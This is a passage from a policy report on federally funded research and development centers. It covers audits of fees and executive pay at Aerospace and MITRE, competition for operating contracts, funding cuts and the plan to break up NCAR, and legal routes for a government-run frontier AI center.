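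GAO told Congress that the Defense Department's inspector general had concluded in December 1994 that centers spent $43 million of their $46.9 million in fees for fiscal year 1992, or 92%, on items that fees should not have funded. Most of the $43 million went to independent research that the operators should have charged to overhead. The rest went to expenses that the government does not normally allow and to future needs, and the inspector general considered neither necessary for running the centers. This was a serious complaint about auditing, because a fee gets less scrutiny than a reimbursed cost, but it did not show that the operators had wasted 92% of their fees.

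### Executive pay at Aerospace

GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (February 1995), a report to Congress, says that total salaries for Aerospace's executives rose 78% between September 1991 and September 1994, from $2.75 million to $4.91 million. Over the same period, the number of other staff fell 17%, from 3,973 to 3,303.

Higher salaries explain only part of the increase. The average executive salary rose 23%, to about $153,300, while the number of executives rose from 22 to 32. If the number had stayed at 22, total executive salaries would have risen by about $0.6 million instead of $2.2 million. Some of the new executives had presumably already been on the payroll in lower positions, so the extra cost to the government was less than $2.2 million.

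The 12 corporate officers received an average of about $240,200 in salary and benefits. The highest-paid received $414,691, including $117,000 for a retirement plan open only to officers. Officers also had company cars for personal use and coupons for airline upgrades, and two had home security systems.

The dispute with the Air Force began in June 1992, when Aerospace gave its executives a special raise averaging 13%. It gave the Air Force three weeks' notice, which the Air Force thought was too little time to check whether the raise was reasonable. Aerospace replied that its pay had fallen behind industry's, that technical managers earned too little compared with the people they supervised, and that it had expected its budget to grow. But before the raise, it had cut 423 jobs through layoffs and early retirement.

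The Defense Contract Audit Agency's judgment of Aerospace's pay depended heavily on the comparison it used. In December 1993 its auditors classified $4.7 million of compensation over two years as unreasonable. Aerospace objected that the auditors' market survey left out bonuses paid to executives at other companies, and the auditors agreed. By March 1994 they had reduced the figure to $2.1 million and no longer questioned the officers' salaries. They challenged another $2.1 million, mostly officers' benefits, because Aerospace had not documented it adequately. Aerospace rejected the revised findings too.

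GAO did not decide whether pay at Aerospace was reasonable. The Air Force and Aerospace agreed to hold back about $1.4 million of the company's billings until the Air Force had assessed the salaries of Aerospace's technical staff. Aerospace also had to give 60 days' notice of any major raise not included in the estimated contract cost.

### What the fees paid for

In fiscal year 1993, Aerospace spent $1.9 million from its pooled funds on expenses that the government had not reimbursed. The largest categories were $562,000 for charitable contributions and $521,500 for seeking new business. It also spent $58,700 on officers' personal use of company cars, mostly for commuting, and more than $4,000 for 36 spouses and guests to attend a banquet honoring the developers of the Global Positioning System. The $1.9 million was less than 0.5% of the cost of the Air Force contract.

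The new-business spending matters more than the banquet because it shows how hard it was to enforce a limit on pooled money. The Air Force had agreed to reimburse up to $400,000 of these expenses in 1993 and told Aerospace not to pay for any more from its fee, but that instruction was not in the contract. Aerospace spent another $551,500 and said almost all of it came from corporate funds other than the fee. Its interest and other fees that year, about $1.1 million, were enough to cover this. But using that money to look for customers left less for its other expenses, which the Air Force's fee helped pay for.

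Aerospace said it needed customers outside the Defense Department to keep skilled staff as defense budgets fell, and that more customers meant lower overhead charges for the Air Force. It defended the contributions as a way to help with hiring and community relations, and noted that it had disclosed them.

The MITRE report contained more embarrassing details. Defense Contract Audit Agency auditors had reviewed what MITRE did with its fees in fiscal year 1993 and concluded that only 11% of the spending they examined was "ordinary and necessary". Since nobody had defined the phrase, that percentage depended heavily on the auditors' own judgment. Their examples included:

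- $37,719 for an executive holiday party, about $110 for each of the 342 guests;
- $21,208 for a reception and dinners for the trustees, and $2,500 for a luncheon and tour for their spouses;
- $5,547 for a security system at the president's home;
- a "miscellaneous" relocation allowance of $31,292 for the president.

The auditors also found that MITRE had used its fee to pay some costs that the government would ordinarily have reimbursed, so those costs were not routinely audited.

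GAO found similar spending in 1994, including $689,265 in miscellaneous relocation allowances, an average of $5,696 per employee who moved. It also questioned whether defense money was subsidizing other customers. The head of MITRE's air-traffic division took a $6,486 first-class flight to a conference in London, which MITRE acknowledged was related to its work for foreign governments. MITRE claimed the $2,471 price of a coach ticket as a reimbursable cost and charged the remaining $4,015 to its pooled fee account.

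MITRE answered that its spending was comparable to that of commercial companies and that it needed such benefits to attract and keep good technical staff and managers. This is a fair argument for relocation allowances, since MITRE competed with those companies for engineers, but a weaker one for a luncheon for trustees' spouses. MITRE suspended the executive party but planned to keep the company cars and relocation allowances.

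The Defense Department said that neither report on fees described anything improper under existing rules. That was probably true, but the rules were so vague that almost no expense could have broken them. GAO recommended that the department specify, as far as practical, which costs a fee could and could not cover. The department agreed. Its review in May had proposed dropping the phrase "ordinary and necessary", but later editions of the defense procurement rules kept it.

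### The limits Congress set

Without waiting for better guidance, Congress restricted charitable contributions in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1995, and Aerospace and MITRE stopped making them with the department's money. The appropriations act for the same year barred the use of defense appropriations to pay anyone at a defense center more than the salary for Level I of the Executive Schedule, the scale for the government's top appointed officials. That salary was then $148,400, and 16 Aerospace executives earned more. The limit took effect on July 1, 1995, to give them time to adjust.

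Restrictions on fees are still part of the yearly appropriations act. Under Section 8026 of the 2026 act, a defense center may not use the department's money, through a fee or any other form of payment, for four purposes:

- *New buildings.* The ban applies to buildings that are not on a military installation. It has the same aim as the law that followed the Hardy inquiry, but covers all the defense centers.
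- *Cost sharing.* Some government grants require the recipient to pay part of a project's cost. A center cannot use defense money for its part, which would make the department a hidden sponsor of another agency's project.
- *Overruns.* A center cannot use a fee to absorb the extra cost when a contract goes over budget. Otherwise it could underprice a job and let the department make up the loss.
- *Charitable gifts.* The ban covers certain contributions but lets employees take part in community service.

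The section applies to any form of payment, so an operator cannot avoid it by moving a forbidden expense from its fee to its overhead. But it does not mention company cars, parties, first-class travel or relocation allowances, which caused much of the embarrassment in the 1990s. Control of those expenses still depends on procurement rules and what each contracting officer negotiates.

Section 8026 also bars members of a center's board and advisory panels, and most consultants, from receiving compensation from more than one center in the same year, although centers can pay their travel expenses. The rule addresses divided loyalties as well as cost, since a trustee paid by two centers would have an interest in both. In 1993 the defense centers had 186 trustees and other management advisers, according to GAO's *Defense Research and Development*. Three centers, including the Institute for Defense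 Analyses, operated entirely on money derived from the federal government. Five others, including MITRE and Aerospace, also used nonfederal money for trustees and advisers, so they could have avoided a limit on federal money alone more easily.

The 2026 section does not cap executives' salaries, but operators are subject to a general law on contractors' pay. The Bipartisan Budget Act of 2013 limited what the government would reimburse for any one contractor employee to $487,000 a year, with annual increases in line with private-sector pay. The limit for 2025 was $671,000. It covers salary, bonuses, deferred pay and employers' contributions to retirement savings plans. Agencies may make narrow exceptions for scientists, engineers and other specialists whose skills they need.

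### Whether costs fell or moved

The cap limits only what the government reimburses, so an operator can pay its executives more. If an operator paid its president $1 million in 2025, the government would reimburse at most $671,000, and the operator would have to cover the other $329,000. A company with large commercial sales could use its profits. At a center that depends on federal money, the most likely source is the fee, which the government also pays. If the sponsor accepted the $329,000 as a necessary expense, it could include that amount when calculating the next fee, and the cap would then save the government nothing.

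The 1995 limit was stricter because it applied to pay from defense appropriations, which would normally include pay from Defense Department fees. But it set the same ceiling regardless of job or local cost of living. The current cap is much higher, which gives operators more room to compete for staff.

Even before these limits took effect, Aerospace moved pay between the two accounts without changing what the executives received. Through fiscal year 1993, it used corporate funds to pay the part of its president's salary that exceeded Level II of the Executive Schedule, partly to avoid arguments with auditors. In 1994 it charged the whole salary to the government as a reimbursable cost. It also reported two $30,000 hiring bonuses as reimbursable, then moved them to corporate funds because procurement rules did not allow the government to reimburse them.

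The same thing happened on a larger scale at MITRE. The Army and Air Force together paid it $17.8 million in fees for fiscal year 1994 and $5.7 million for 1995, a drop of 68%. But $12.4 million of the 1994 total was for independent research, which the services then began to reimburse through overhead. This change brought the research under normal audit, but it also accounts for the entire drop in the fee. Excluding research, the fee rose slightly, from $5.4 million to $5.7 million.

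MITRE dropped the executive party, and both companies stopped making charitable gifts with defense money. But MITRE's record suggests that such restraint may not last without a rule. In the late 1980s it promised the Air Force smaller and cheaper holiday parties, yet in 1993 it still spent $37,719 on one. The ban on charitable gifts is easier to enforce because it is in the law and names the expense.

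Public records do not show whether the pay cap works the same way. Nonprofit operators must publish tax returns listing their top executives' pay, but the returns do not show how much of it the government reimbursed and how much came from fees or other income. A sponsor could find out by requiring operators to report the source of any pay above the cap. In 1995 Army and Air Force contracting officers began using detailed quarterly reports to monitor how MITRE spent its fees, and similar reports could cover salaries.

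## Replacing an operator, cutting a center or closing it

Limits on fees and pay affect how much an operator earns from a center. A sponsor can also replace the operator, keep it but cut its funding, or end the center's FFRDC status. Ending that status requires a decision by the agency's head, based on a comprehensive review. Replacing an operator usually requires a competition that takes more than a year. A sponsor can cut funding without a comprehensive review or a competition.

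### Competition for the Energy Department's laboratories

Some centers have had the same operator since they began. RAND has run Project Air Force since 1946, and the nonprofit Associated Universities has run the National Radio Astronomy Observatory since 1956. Gallo reports that members of Congress, GAO and others have criticized agencies for renewing such contracts without competition, which the critics consider the best way to lower costs and improve quality.

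The Energy Department has the most experience with competition. It held only three competitions for its management contracts between 1984 and 1994. In 1996 it adopted a policy favoring competition, and from fiscal year 1998 to 2009 Congress required it in the yearly appropriations acts. The department could extend a contract without competition only if the secretary granted a waiver and explained it in detail to the appropriations committees.

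Government Executive's *Renewing Energy* (2004) describes the Energy Department's plan to open more than $4 billion in contracts to bidders for the first time, covering the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore, Lawrence Berkeley, Ames and Argonne laboratories. According to Government Executive's *Energy to open more nuclear lab contracts to competition* (2004), a new budget law required four of these competitions, and the department had already decided to hold the one for Los Alamos. The University of California ran three of the five laboratories and still runs Lawrence Berkeley. Iowa State University still runs Ames, and a University of Chicago company runs Argonne.

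The Department of Energy's *Policy Regarding the Competition of Contracts* (2009), signed by Energy Secretary Steven Chu, reports discouraging results from these competitions. Although the department had tried to attract rivals with workshops, draft solicitations and significantly larger fees, each recent competition at its Office of Science laboratories drew only one proposal, from the existing operator or a new company that included it. Four competitions at other laboratories drew several bidders, but in three of them the existing operator had a substantial part in the winning team.

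Each competition took at least 18 months of department staff time, and contractors regularly reported spending $3 million to $5 million on a bid. The department concluded that new operators had mostly not outperformed the old ones, and that the improvements it saw might have happened without competition. Critics also complained that direct costs rose significantly when for-profit companies replaced universities.

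The department was defending its own discretion when it wrote this. Congress had just left the competition requirement out of the appropriations act, and the new policy let the secretary decide case by case. Comparing old and new operators also misses the extra effort an operator may make because it could lose the contract. A commission that reported to the department in 2003 argued that competition could produce discipline that oversight alone could not.

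But a threat of competition works only if a rival is likely to bid, and the Office of Science's operators had good reason to expect no rival bids. A rival needs managers and scientists who know the site, and most of them already work for the incumbent. The $5 million cost of bidding probably doesn't deter rivals, because it is small compared with a contract to run a laboratory that spends $1 billion a year.

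Under the 2009 policy, the Department of Energy generally holds a competition when an operator has performed badly, when lower costs or better work seem likely, when credible alternatives exist or when the laboratory's mission is changing. The department's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* page still refers readers to this policy.

### Los Alamos, 2006 and 2018

The University of California ran Los Alamos for decades before the Department of Energy put the contract up for bids. The laboratory had serious security and safety problems. Two computer hard drives went missing in 2000, and the laboratory closed for seven months in 2004. A new operating company took over in 2006, with the university as one of its partners.

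The problems continued under the new company. Gallo cites a 2016 investigation that found the laboratory had mishandled hazardous waste, and an accident that injured nine workers during routine maintenance of an electrical substation. In 2018 the department awarded the contract to Triad National Security because of concerns about the previous operator's performance, including on health and safety. Triad's partners are Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California.

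Journalists asked how much would improve with one of the previous managers on the new team. The department had some reason to accept the university, which knew the laboratory's science and could reassure its staff. But because the university was a partner in both companies, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the earlier failures came from the university, its partners or the laboratory itself. The site and its hazardous work stayed the same, and most employees normally keep their jobs when a laboratory changes operators.

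### Why the Defense Department rarely looks for another operator

In 2008 GAO found that most agencies required competition for the contracts to run their centers, but the Defense Department still awarded them directly to the existing operators. The department responded to criticism by making its reviews more detailed, but when GAO looked again in 2022, all of the department's ten centers still had contracts awarded without competition.

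Replacing the operator would also be harder at some defense centers, because those centers are part of the operator's own organization and not federal sites. If the Air Force ended its agreement with RAND, it could not transfer Project Air Force's analysts to another think tank unless the analysts agreed to move.

Sponsors may also avoid competition for convenience. NASA's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had not assessed possible competitors to run the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, although the FAR required it to, and so could not know whether it was getting the best value. An operator has less reason to fear replacement if its sponsor has not checked who else could do the job.

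### Cuts in 2025

In fiscal year 2025, 14 of the 41 centers spent less on R&D than the year before, according to NCSES, although total spending rose slightly. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's spending fell by $366.3 million, equal to about 14% of the federal R&D money it had spent in 2024. NASA's spending across all centers fell by $371 million, so the laboratory probably bore most of the agency's reduction. NCSES gives no cause, and the drop could have come from a large project ending as easily as from a deliberate cut.

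The Department of Homeland Security's R&D spending at centers fell 22.3%, from $732 million to $569 million. Over the same year, the Defense Department's spending at centers grew by $488 million and the Energy Department's by $278 million.

The reduction at Homeland Security also affected centers it doesn't sponsor. The three centers it does sponsor spent about $378 million of federal money in 2024, based on Gallo's figures, so at least $350 million of the department's $732 million went to centers sponsored by other agencies. Under the FAR, a sponsor is supposed to keep its support reasonably steady, but an outside customer has no such duty and can stop ordering work.

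*FAR Overhaul* requires a sponsor to keep its support for a center steady only to the extent "consistent with agency needs and the sponsoring agreement". A sponsor whose priorities change can therefore cut the center's budget without waiting for the next comprehensive review.

A sponsor can also let a center decline by neglecting its buildings. A White House science council reported in 2024 that the Energy Department's laboratories were 46 years old on average, near the end of their planned life of 40 to 50 years. The department rated nearly 40% of its facilities substandard or inadequate for its mission. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, 64% of facilities are at least 50 years old.

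### MITRE's layoffs and its list of software flaws

In April 2025 MITRE notified Virginia that it would lay off 442 people by June 3. *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees* (JoJack, 2025) linked the decision to 11 contracts that federal agencies had canceled between late January and March 24. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had set up to cut spending, claimed that canceling them saved $28.5 million. The layoffs covered just under 5% of MITRE's roughly 9,400 employees, according to FFXnow's *Federal contractors in Tysons, Reston to lay off workers*. Nextgov's *Industry layoffs mount as cancelled contracts and DOGE efforts take hold* (2025) included them in the 2,425 job losses that 13 contractors announced in Virginia and Maryland.

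The canceled contracts probably explain only part of the layoffs. If a MITRE staff year cost as much as one at the Software Engineering Institute in 2021, $28.5 million would pay for about 70 people for one year. The New York Times also found many errors in DOGE's figures. MITRE did not mention the cancellations in its statement and said that it continuously assessed its "costs, value and technical capabilities".

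MITRE was losing more civil work than the 11 canceled contracts. Its five centers for civil agencies spent about $968 million of federal money in fiscal year 2024 and about $800 million in 2025, while its defense center grew. Virginia Business' *Government Contractors* (2025) put MITRE's workforce at about 8,000 by September, which implies a much larger drop than the announced layoffs, though the counts may not be comparable. MITRE more likely cut staff because it expected civil agencies to keep buying less, although *Government Contractors* attributed the layoffs to the canceled contracts.

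Also in April 2025, MITRE nearly lost its government contract to run CVE, the public list that gives each known software vulnerability a standard identifier. The government extended the contract just before it expired. JoJack's list of the agencies behind the 11 cancellations does not include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which pays for CVE. This looks like a late renewal rather than a cancellation, but the effect on CVE's users could have been the same.

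Security teams around the world use CVE, but its funding depended on one agency renewing one contract on time. Virginia Business reported that some members of CVE's board had spent the previous year planning to reduce this risk by moving the list to its own nonprofit foundation.

### Transfer, phase-out and loss of status

A sponsor that decides to give up a center must tell the other agencies that use it and give them a chance to take over. If none does, the sponsor must phase out the center under the terms of the sponsoring agreement. The rules set no timetable for this and, unlike the rules for creating a center, require no public notice.

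A center can lose its status with little public explanation. NCSES records that a center for the federal judiciary, which MITRE ran, was "decertified as an FFRDC on 31 January 2021" but gives no reason. MITRE continued to run its other centers.

A center's work can continue after it loses its FFRDC status. The Green Bank Observatory became a separate FFRDC in October 2016, when it split from the National Radio Astronomy Observatory. It lost that status when it rejoined in October 2024. An organization that loses FFRDC status can also continue as an ordinary contractor if it finds customers.

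### The plan to break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research

The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Boulder, Colorado, studies weather and climate. A consortium of universities, the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), has managed it for the National Science Foundation since 1960. The center spent $177 million of federal money on R&D in fiscal year 2024.

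In December 2025 Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, announced that the administration would break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). He called it "one of the largest sources of climate alarmism in the country" and said that any vital activities would move elsewhere. *Inside the White House Plans for NCAR* (Zhang, 2026) describes internal emails that later came out in court. Vought had approved the decision by November. His staff proposed action against research on climate change and atmospheric chemistry, and planned to transfer the supercomputing center, two research aircraft and a solar observatory to other operators.

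The staff sometimes disagreed about which work was about climate. One official listed the atmospheric chemistry program as consistent with the administration's policy because it supported weather forecasting. Another replied that the administration opposed the program because its research informed emissions rules it did not support. The National Science Foundation's leaders also had a managerial concern that the center might be too large and complex to adapt to changing priorities.

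In January 2026, the foundation asked for public comments by March 13. On February 12, it told UCAR that it had already decided to transfer the supercomputing center, which the University of Wyoming was to run. UCAR sued on March 16. The suit also challenges funding cuts (Pampuro, *Judge keeps control of supercomputer with Colorado climate lab*).

On June 1 Judge Richard Brooke Jackson temporarily blocked the transfer. He found that the foundation had given no reason for its decision and had not followed its own process for public comment, according to *Judge Temporarily Blocks Transfer of NCAR Supercomputer* (Zhang, 2026). The sequence of events suggested to him that the outcome was "predetermined", and he found no evidence that the foundation had ever complained about UCAR's management. He also thought the administration's dispute with Colorado might have motivated the decision. President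 Trump had demanded that the governor release Tina Peters, a former elections clerk in prison for tampering with voting machines.

The threat had already damaged the center. Eight people who worked directly with the supercomputing systems had left, along with 16 from other UCAR laboratories and facilities, and UCAR was struggling to recruit replacements. The judge also accepted that the transfer could lower UCAR's credit rating and leave it unable to meet its other contracts.

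The injunction is temporary and covers only the supercomputing center. On August 20 the Environmental Defense Fund filed a separate suit over the rest of the plan. The group argues that the administration has no authority to close the center (Clark, 2026, *Lawsuit challenges Trump effort to quash climate research*). It asked the court to stop the administration from ending the climate programs and closing the Mesa Lab, NCAR's headquarters (Lotshaw, 2026, *Suit Says 'Animus' Driving Feds' Push To Gut Climate Work*). In late October UCAR was still managing NCAR for the foundation (Merket, 2026, *UCAR and NSF NCAR researchers honored by AMS and AGU*). So far the center has kept its status and its operator, but its future depends partly on the two lawsuits.

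UCAR's early success in court may not help other operators much. UCAR manages NCAR under cooperative agreements, a form of federal assistance, according to its complaint, *University Corporation for Atmospheric Research v. National Science Foundation et al* (2026). Most centers work under procurement contracts, which the government can normally end for its own convenience. If it does, the operator can usually recover some costs but has a weaker claim to keep the work.

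### Independence with one main customer

The FAR requires a center to be objective and independent, but nearly all its money comes from a government that can withdraw it. A center that loses funding because its sponsor dislikes its findings has few ways to replace the money, partly because centers are barred from competing and, at the Defense Department, from doing commercial work.

This is arguably how the arrangement should work. An elected government can decide what research to buy, and a center's independence covers only how it does that research. By this reasoning, the administration could stop paying for climate research without interfering with any finding. The argument is weaker when officials object to research because of the regulations its results might support. Scientists at other centers could then reasonably conclude that unwelcome results put their funding at risk.

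The decision about NCAR also came from above its sponsor, the National Science Foundation. The White House budget office decided first, and the foundation asked for comments afterward. A good relationship with its sponsor gives a center limited protection if officials above the sponsor can overrule it.

A center's best protection is probably that the government needs its work. The Energy Department changed the operator at Los Alamos twice but kept the laboratory, which does nuclear weapons work that no company could quickly take over. That need protects the center more than its operator, though the University of California's long tenure at Los Alamos suggests that an operator can also become hard to remove. The government is therefore least able to drop the centers where a failure would do the most harm.

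Having several customers protects an operator only a little, because they may all be parts of the same government. MITRE could survive cuts that would have crippled an operator with one sponsor, but seven federal offices canceled 11 of its contracts within about two months in early 2025.

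## Proposals and legal routes for a government-captive frontier AI center

Several proposals would put AI work into an FFRDC or a similar body, but none of the prominent ones appears to specify an FFRDC for building frontier models. The proposals that specify an FFRDC would use it for research or for testing models, while those that call for the government to build frontier models include little detail about the builder's legal form.

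### Computing for researchers

Most universities cannot afford the computers that advanced AI research needs. Stanford researchers proposed a National Research Cloud in 2021 to give academics shared access to such machines, and a federal task force published a plan with the same aim in 2023. The National Science Foundation began a pilot, the National AI Research Resource, in 2024. Jamison (2026), in *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*, reports that the pilot has supported more than 800 projects and that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run a permanent operations center with the University of Texas at Austin. According to Tech Brew (2025), the foundation planned to spend $35 million a year on the center for up to five years.

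The foundation therefore chose a university-run service. Stanford HAI (2022), the university's institute for human-centered AI, did consider the FFRDC for a different project, a research institute shared by several countries. It also discussed cooperative research centers and binational organizations.

### Testing models

The fullest proposal for a new AI center is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. The Commerce Department would sponsor the laboratory, which would evaluate models, develop methods for international standards, look for security flaws and advise on export controls. It would not train models on an industrial scale, because evaluators can experiment on models that companies have already built.

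The federation, a policy research group, bases much of its case for a center on hiring. It says new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most federal employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. A center could pay more than the civil service and let researchers publish. The federation describes a prototype with dozens of staff, costing a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and $130 million a year.

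To found the laboratory, Commerce would have to show that existing sources cannot meet its needs. The federation argues that existing centers concentrate on defense, cybersecurity or scientific discovery. That is true of their current missions, but sponsors can change them. Commerce already sponsors MITRE's cybersecurity center and could try to widen its work before founding another.

Another of the group's memos, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, proposes keeping testing inside the government by enlarging the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's own testing office. CAISI had a budget of about $10 million in mid-2025. The larger office would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up, and would use special hiring powers to recruit 80 to 150 technical staff. A bill in Congress, H.R. 8516, would also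 keep CAISI inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and give it a basis in law.

Existing centers could also do some of the testing. Executive Order 14409 provides for classified tests of AI models and for "trusted partners" but sets no criteria for choosing the partners. One proposal about the order, in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, would have the Defense Department designate qualified FFRDCs, such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, as outside assessors.

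### Building frontier models

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes the commission and takes a government-controlled project as its starting point. It gives security as a reason for government involvement, citing RAND's finding that without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

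Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in "The Project," chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, that the government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built with today's components could expose its data centers to Chinese sabotage, because moving the supply chain to the United States would take years. It also finds that frontier developers' security is far too weak to resist spies from hostile states. A government takeover would not fix either problem by itself.

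MITRE came closest to proposing a government laboratory when it commented on the White House's 2025 AI research plan. It urged investment in "federal frontier labs", according to Executive Gov's *MITRE Says US Government Should Invest in AI Research Grand Challenges*, which does not specify their sponsor, budget or legal form. MITRE has an interest in the idea because it would be an obvious candidate to run such a laboratory.

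In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed ownership instead, calling for the federal government to take a 50% stake in AI companies. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, criticizes the plan because it would give the government a reason never to let them fail. A large shareholder can elect directors and collect profits, whereas an FFRDC's sponsor owns no shares and relies on its agreement and funding for control.

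R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government control and ownership of AI. Its author, Adam Thierer, argues that every major technological revolution has produced similar demands for government control. A commentary in Lawfare objects more specifically that a secret, centralized project would concentrate power and undermine public trust in AI. It compares AI with nuclear power, which the public came to distrust partly because of its association with weapons. The objection about power is weaker against a captive center that worked alongside private developers than against one that replaced them.

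### The Genesis Mission

The main federal program for AI at the centers is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created in November 2025 with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission*. The Energy Department leads it and draws on its 17 national laboratories, 16 of which are FFRDCs. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose is to use AI to speed up science. An article in the Hamiltonian Journal points out that the mission has no mechanism for bringing in the private developers that train the largest models.

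The program's first-year portfolio contains 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Much of its computing power comes from companies. In October, 11 partners promised $2.4 billion in tools and credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*, 2026). Anthropic and Google also contributed. The companies probably value their contributions at their own prices.

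Both chambers of Congress rejected the Energy Department's request for $1.2 billion for its AI and quantum office, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate committee's draft bill would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. The Institute for Law & AI notes that an executive order cannot supply new money or legal authority, which would also limit any president who tried to create a frontier center by order.

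Nilanjan Sengupta, an executive at the consulting firm Thoughtworks, described the program's contracting to Executive Gov as a stack of three arrangements:

- *A partnership intermediary.* An outside organization recruits partners on the department's behalf. RTI International, a nonprofit, manages TechWerx, the hub that runs the Genesis consortium.
- *Other transactions.* These are agreements outside the ordinary procurement rules, which agencies use to attract companies that avoid federal contracts.
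- *The laboratories' older agreements.* A company can share research with a laboratory, or pay for work there as a strategic partnership project.

In the Department of Energy's *Sample OT and Project Agreements*, the department signs a funding agreement with the award recipient, and the collaborators divide the intellectual property in a separate project agreement. Teams typically keep ownership of their inventions and the government gets rights to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. The law firm Carlton Fields expects that companies will also have to negotiate terms on data, model sharing, liability and cybersecurity.

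These terms cover joint projects and leave the companies free to train and sell their own models. Companies contribute in the hope of later revenue, according to *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026). The government's laboratories are becoming customers of the frontier developers, which gives the department little control over the developers.

### The accord with developers

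The government's most recent arrangement with the developers is also voluntary. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed an accord with Trump that relies largely on internal and external auditors (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). In October, Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to work on AI. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes the force's planned consultations.

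Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the deadlines that the companies accepted in December. By December 31, each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and to announce a process for keeping its models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they "will aim" for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance.

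An FFRDC's sponsor chooses what to examine and can end the relationship. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, and its own directors review compliance. The government could publicly criticize a company that missed a deadline, but the accord gives it no contract to enforce.

### Five legal routes

A captive frontier center would need a stronger legal basis. The table compares five ways to create one. The time estimates are rough and exclude data center construction.

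| Route | Who must approve | Likely time | Controls that would attach |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Defense Department center | Congress, by lifting the yearly ban; then the department's head | The next appropriations act, then about 18 months | The FAR's rules, the department's stricter instruction, and the yearly limits on spending and fees |
| New Energy or Commerce center | The secretary | About 18 months, perhaps less without a competition | The FAR's rules and the department's own |
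| New task for an existing center | The sponsor, or its agency's head if the basic purpose changes | Months | Those the center already has |
| University Affiliated Research Center | The under secretary for research and engineering | Uncertain, because the department must hold a competition | The department's policies for these centers, with looser limits on competing |
| Special statute | Both chambers and the president | However long the bill takes, then probably a year or more | Whatever Congress writes |

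Congress would have to lift its yearly ban on new Defense Department centers or write an exception before the department could create one for frontier AI. The 60-day wait under Section 4126 could then overlap with the 90-day public notice. The department accepts only nonprofit operators, so today's large developers could not run the center without reorganizing. The new center would also have to share the $2.9 billion that the 2026 act allows for technical work at the ten existing centers, unless Congress raised the limit.

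**A new Energy or Commerce center.** Neither the ban nor Section 4126 prevents this if the center uses no defense money. The secretary could approve the center alone, but Congress would decide whether to fund it, and its rejection of the $1.2 billion request suggests that a far larger sum would be hard to get.

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that setting up a new center takes 18 months. NIST published its first notice for the cybersecurity center in April 2013 and awarded the contract to MITRE 17 months later, in September 2014. The notice period accounted for only three of those months. The 1984 competition law lets an agency establish a center without competition, so a department that had already chosen an operator could move faster, though rival developers would object.

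The departments differ in what they could supervise. Energy has large computing facilities, secure sites and decades of experience with laboratories that do dangerous work, and it lets companies operate those laboratories. Commerce has CAISI, and the federation relies on it to meet the FAR's requirement for government expertise. With $10 million a year, CAISI could perhaps judge a testing laboratory, but it would struggle to judge a developer that spends billions.

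**A new task for an existing center.** This is the quickest route because the contract and controls already exist. In July 2026 the Energy Department changed the operating contract of Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York, to add the operator's duties under a Genesis funding call. A modification prepared for Fermilab, a physics laboratory in Illinois, adds a similar clause. Those changes came about eight months after the executive order.

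Training frontier models would be a much bigger change than joining a research program. If it altered the laboratory's basic purpose, the conditions for founding a center would apply. A sponsor could avoid them by deciding that frontier AI already falls within a laboratory's mission, and the rules give outsiders little chance to object. The laboratory would still need the people and know-how that private developers now have.

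**A University Affiliated Research Center.** The yearly ban and the spending limit apply only to FFRDCs, so the Defense Department could use this route without waiting for Congress. Gallo reports that the under secretary approves such a center only after a review of the department's needs and a competitive selection. Because these centers belong to universities, a developer could take part only by joining one or moving staff there. Federal commitments to individual centers ranged from $355,000 to $963 million in fiscal year 2023, and even the largest would be small for a frontier developer.

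**A special statute.** Congress could remove every obstacle at once by exempting the center from the ban, naming a sponsor, letting the center sell models commercially and authorizing payment for a company. It could also drop the FFRDC form and revive the government institute that David Bell's group outlined in 1962. Setting up the center would still take time. Congress authorized a homeland security center in 2002, and the new department created its first one in April 2004.

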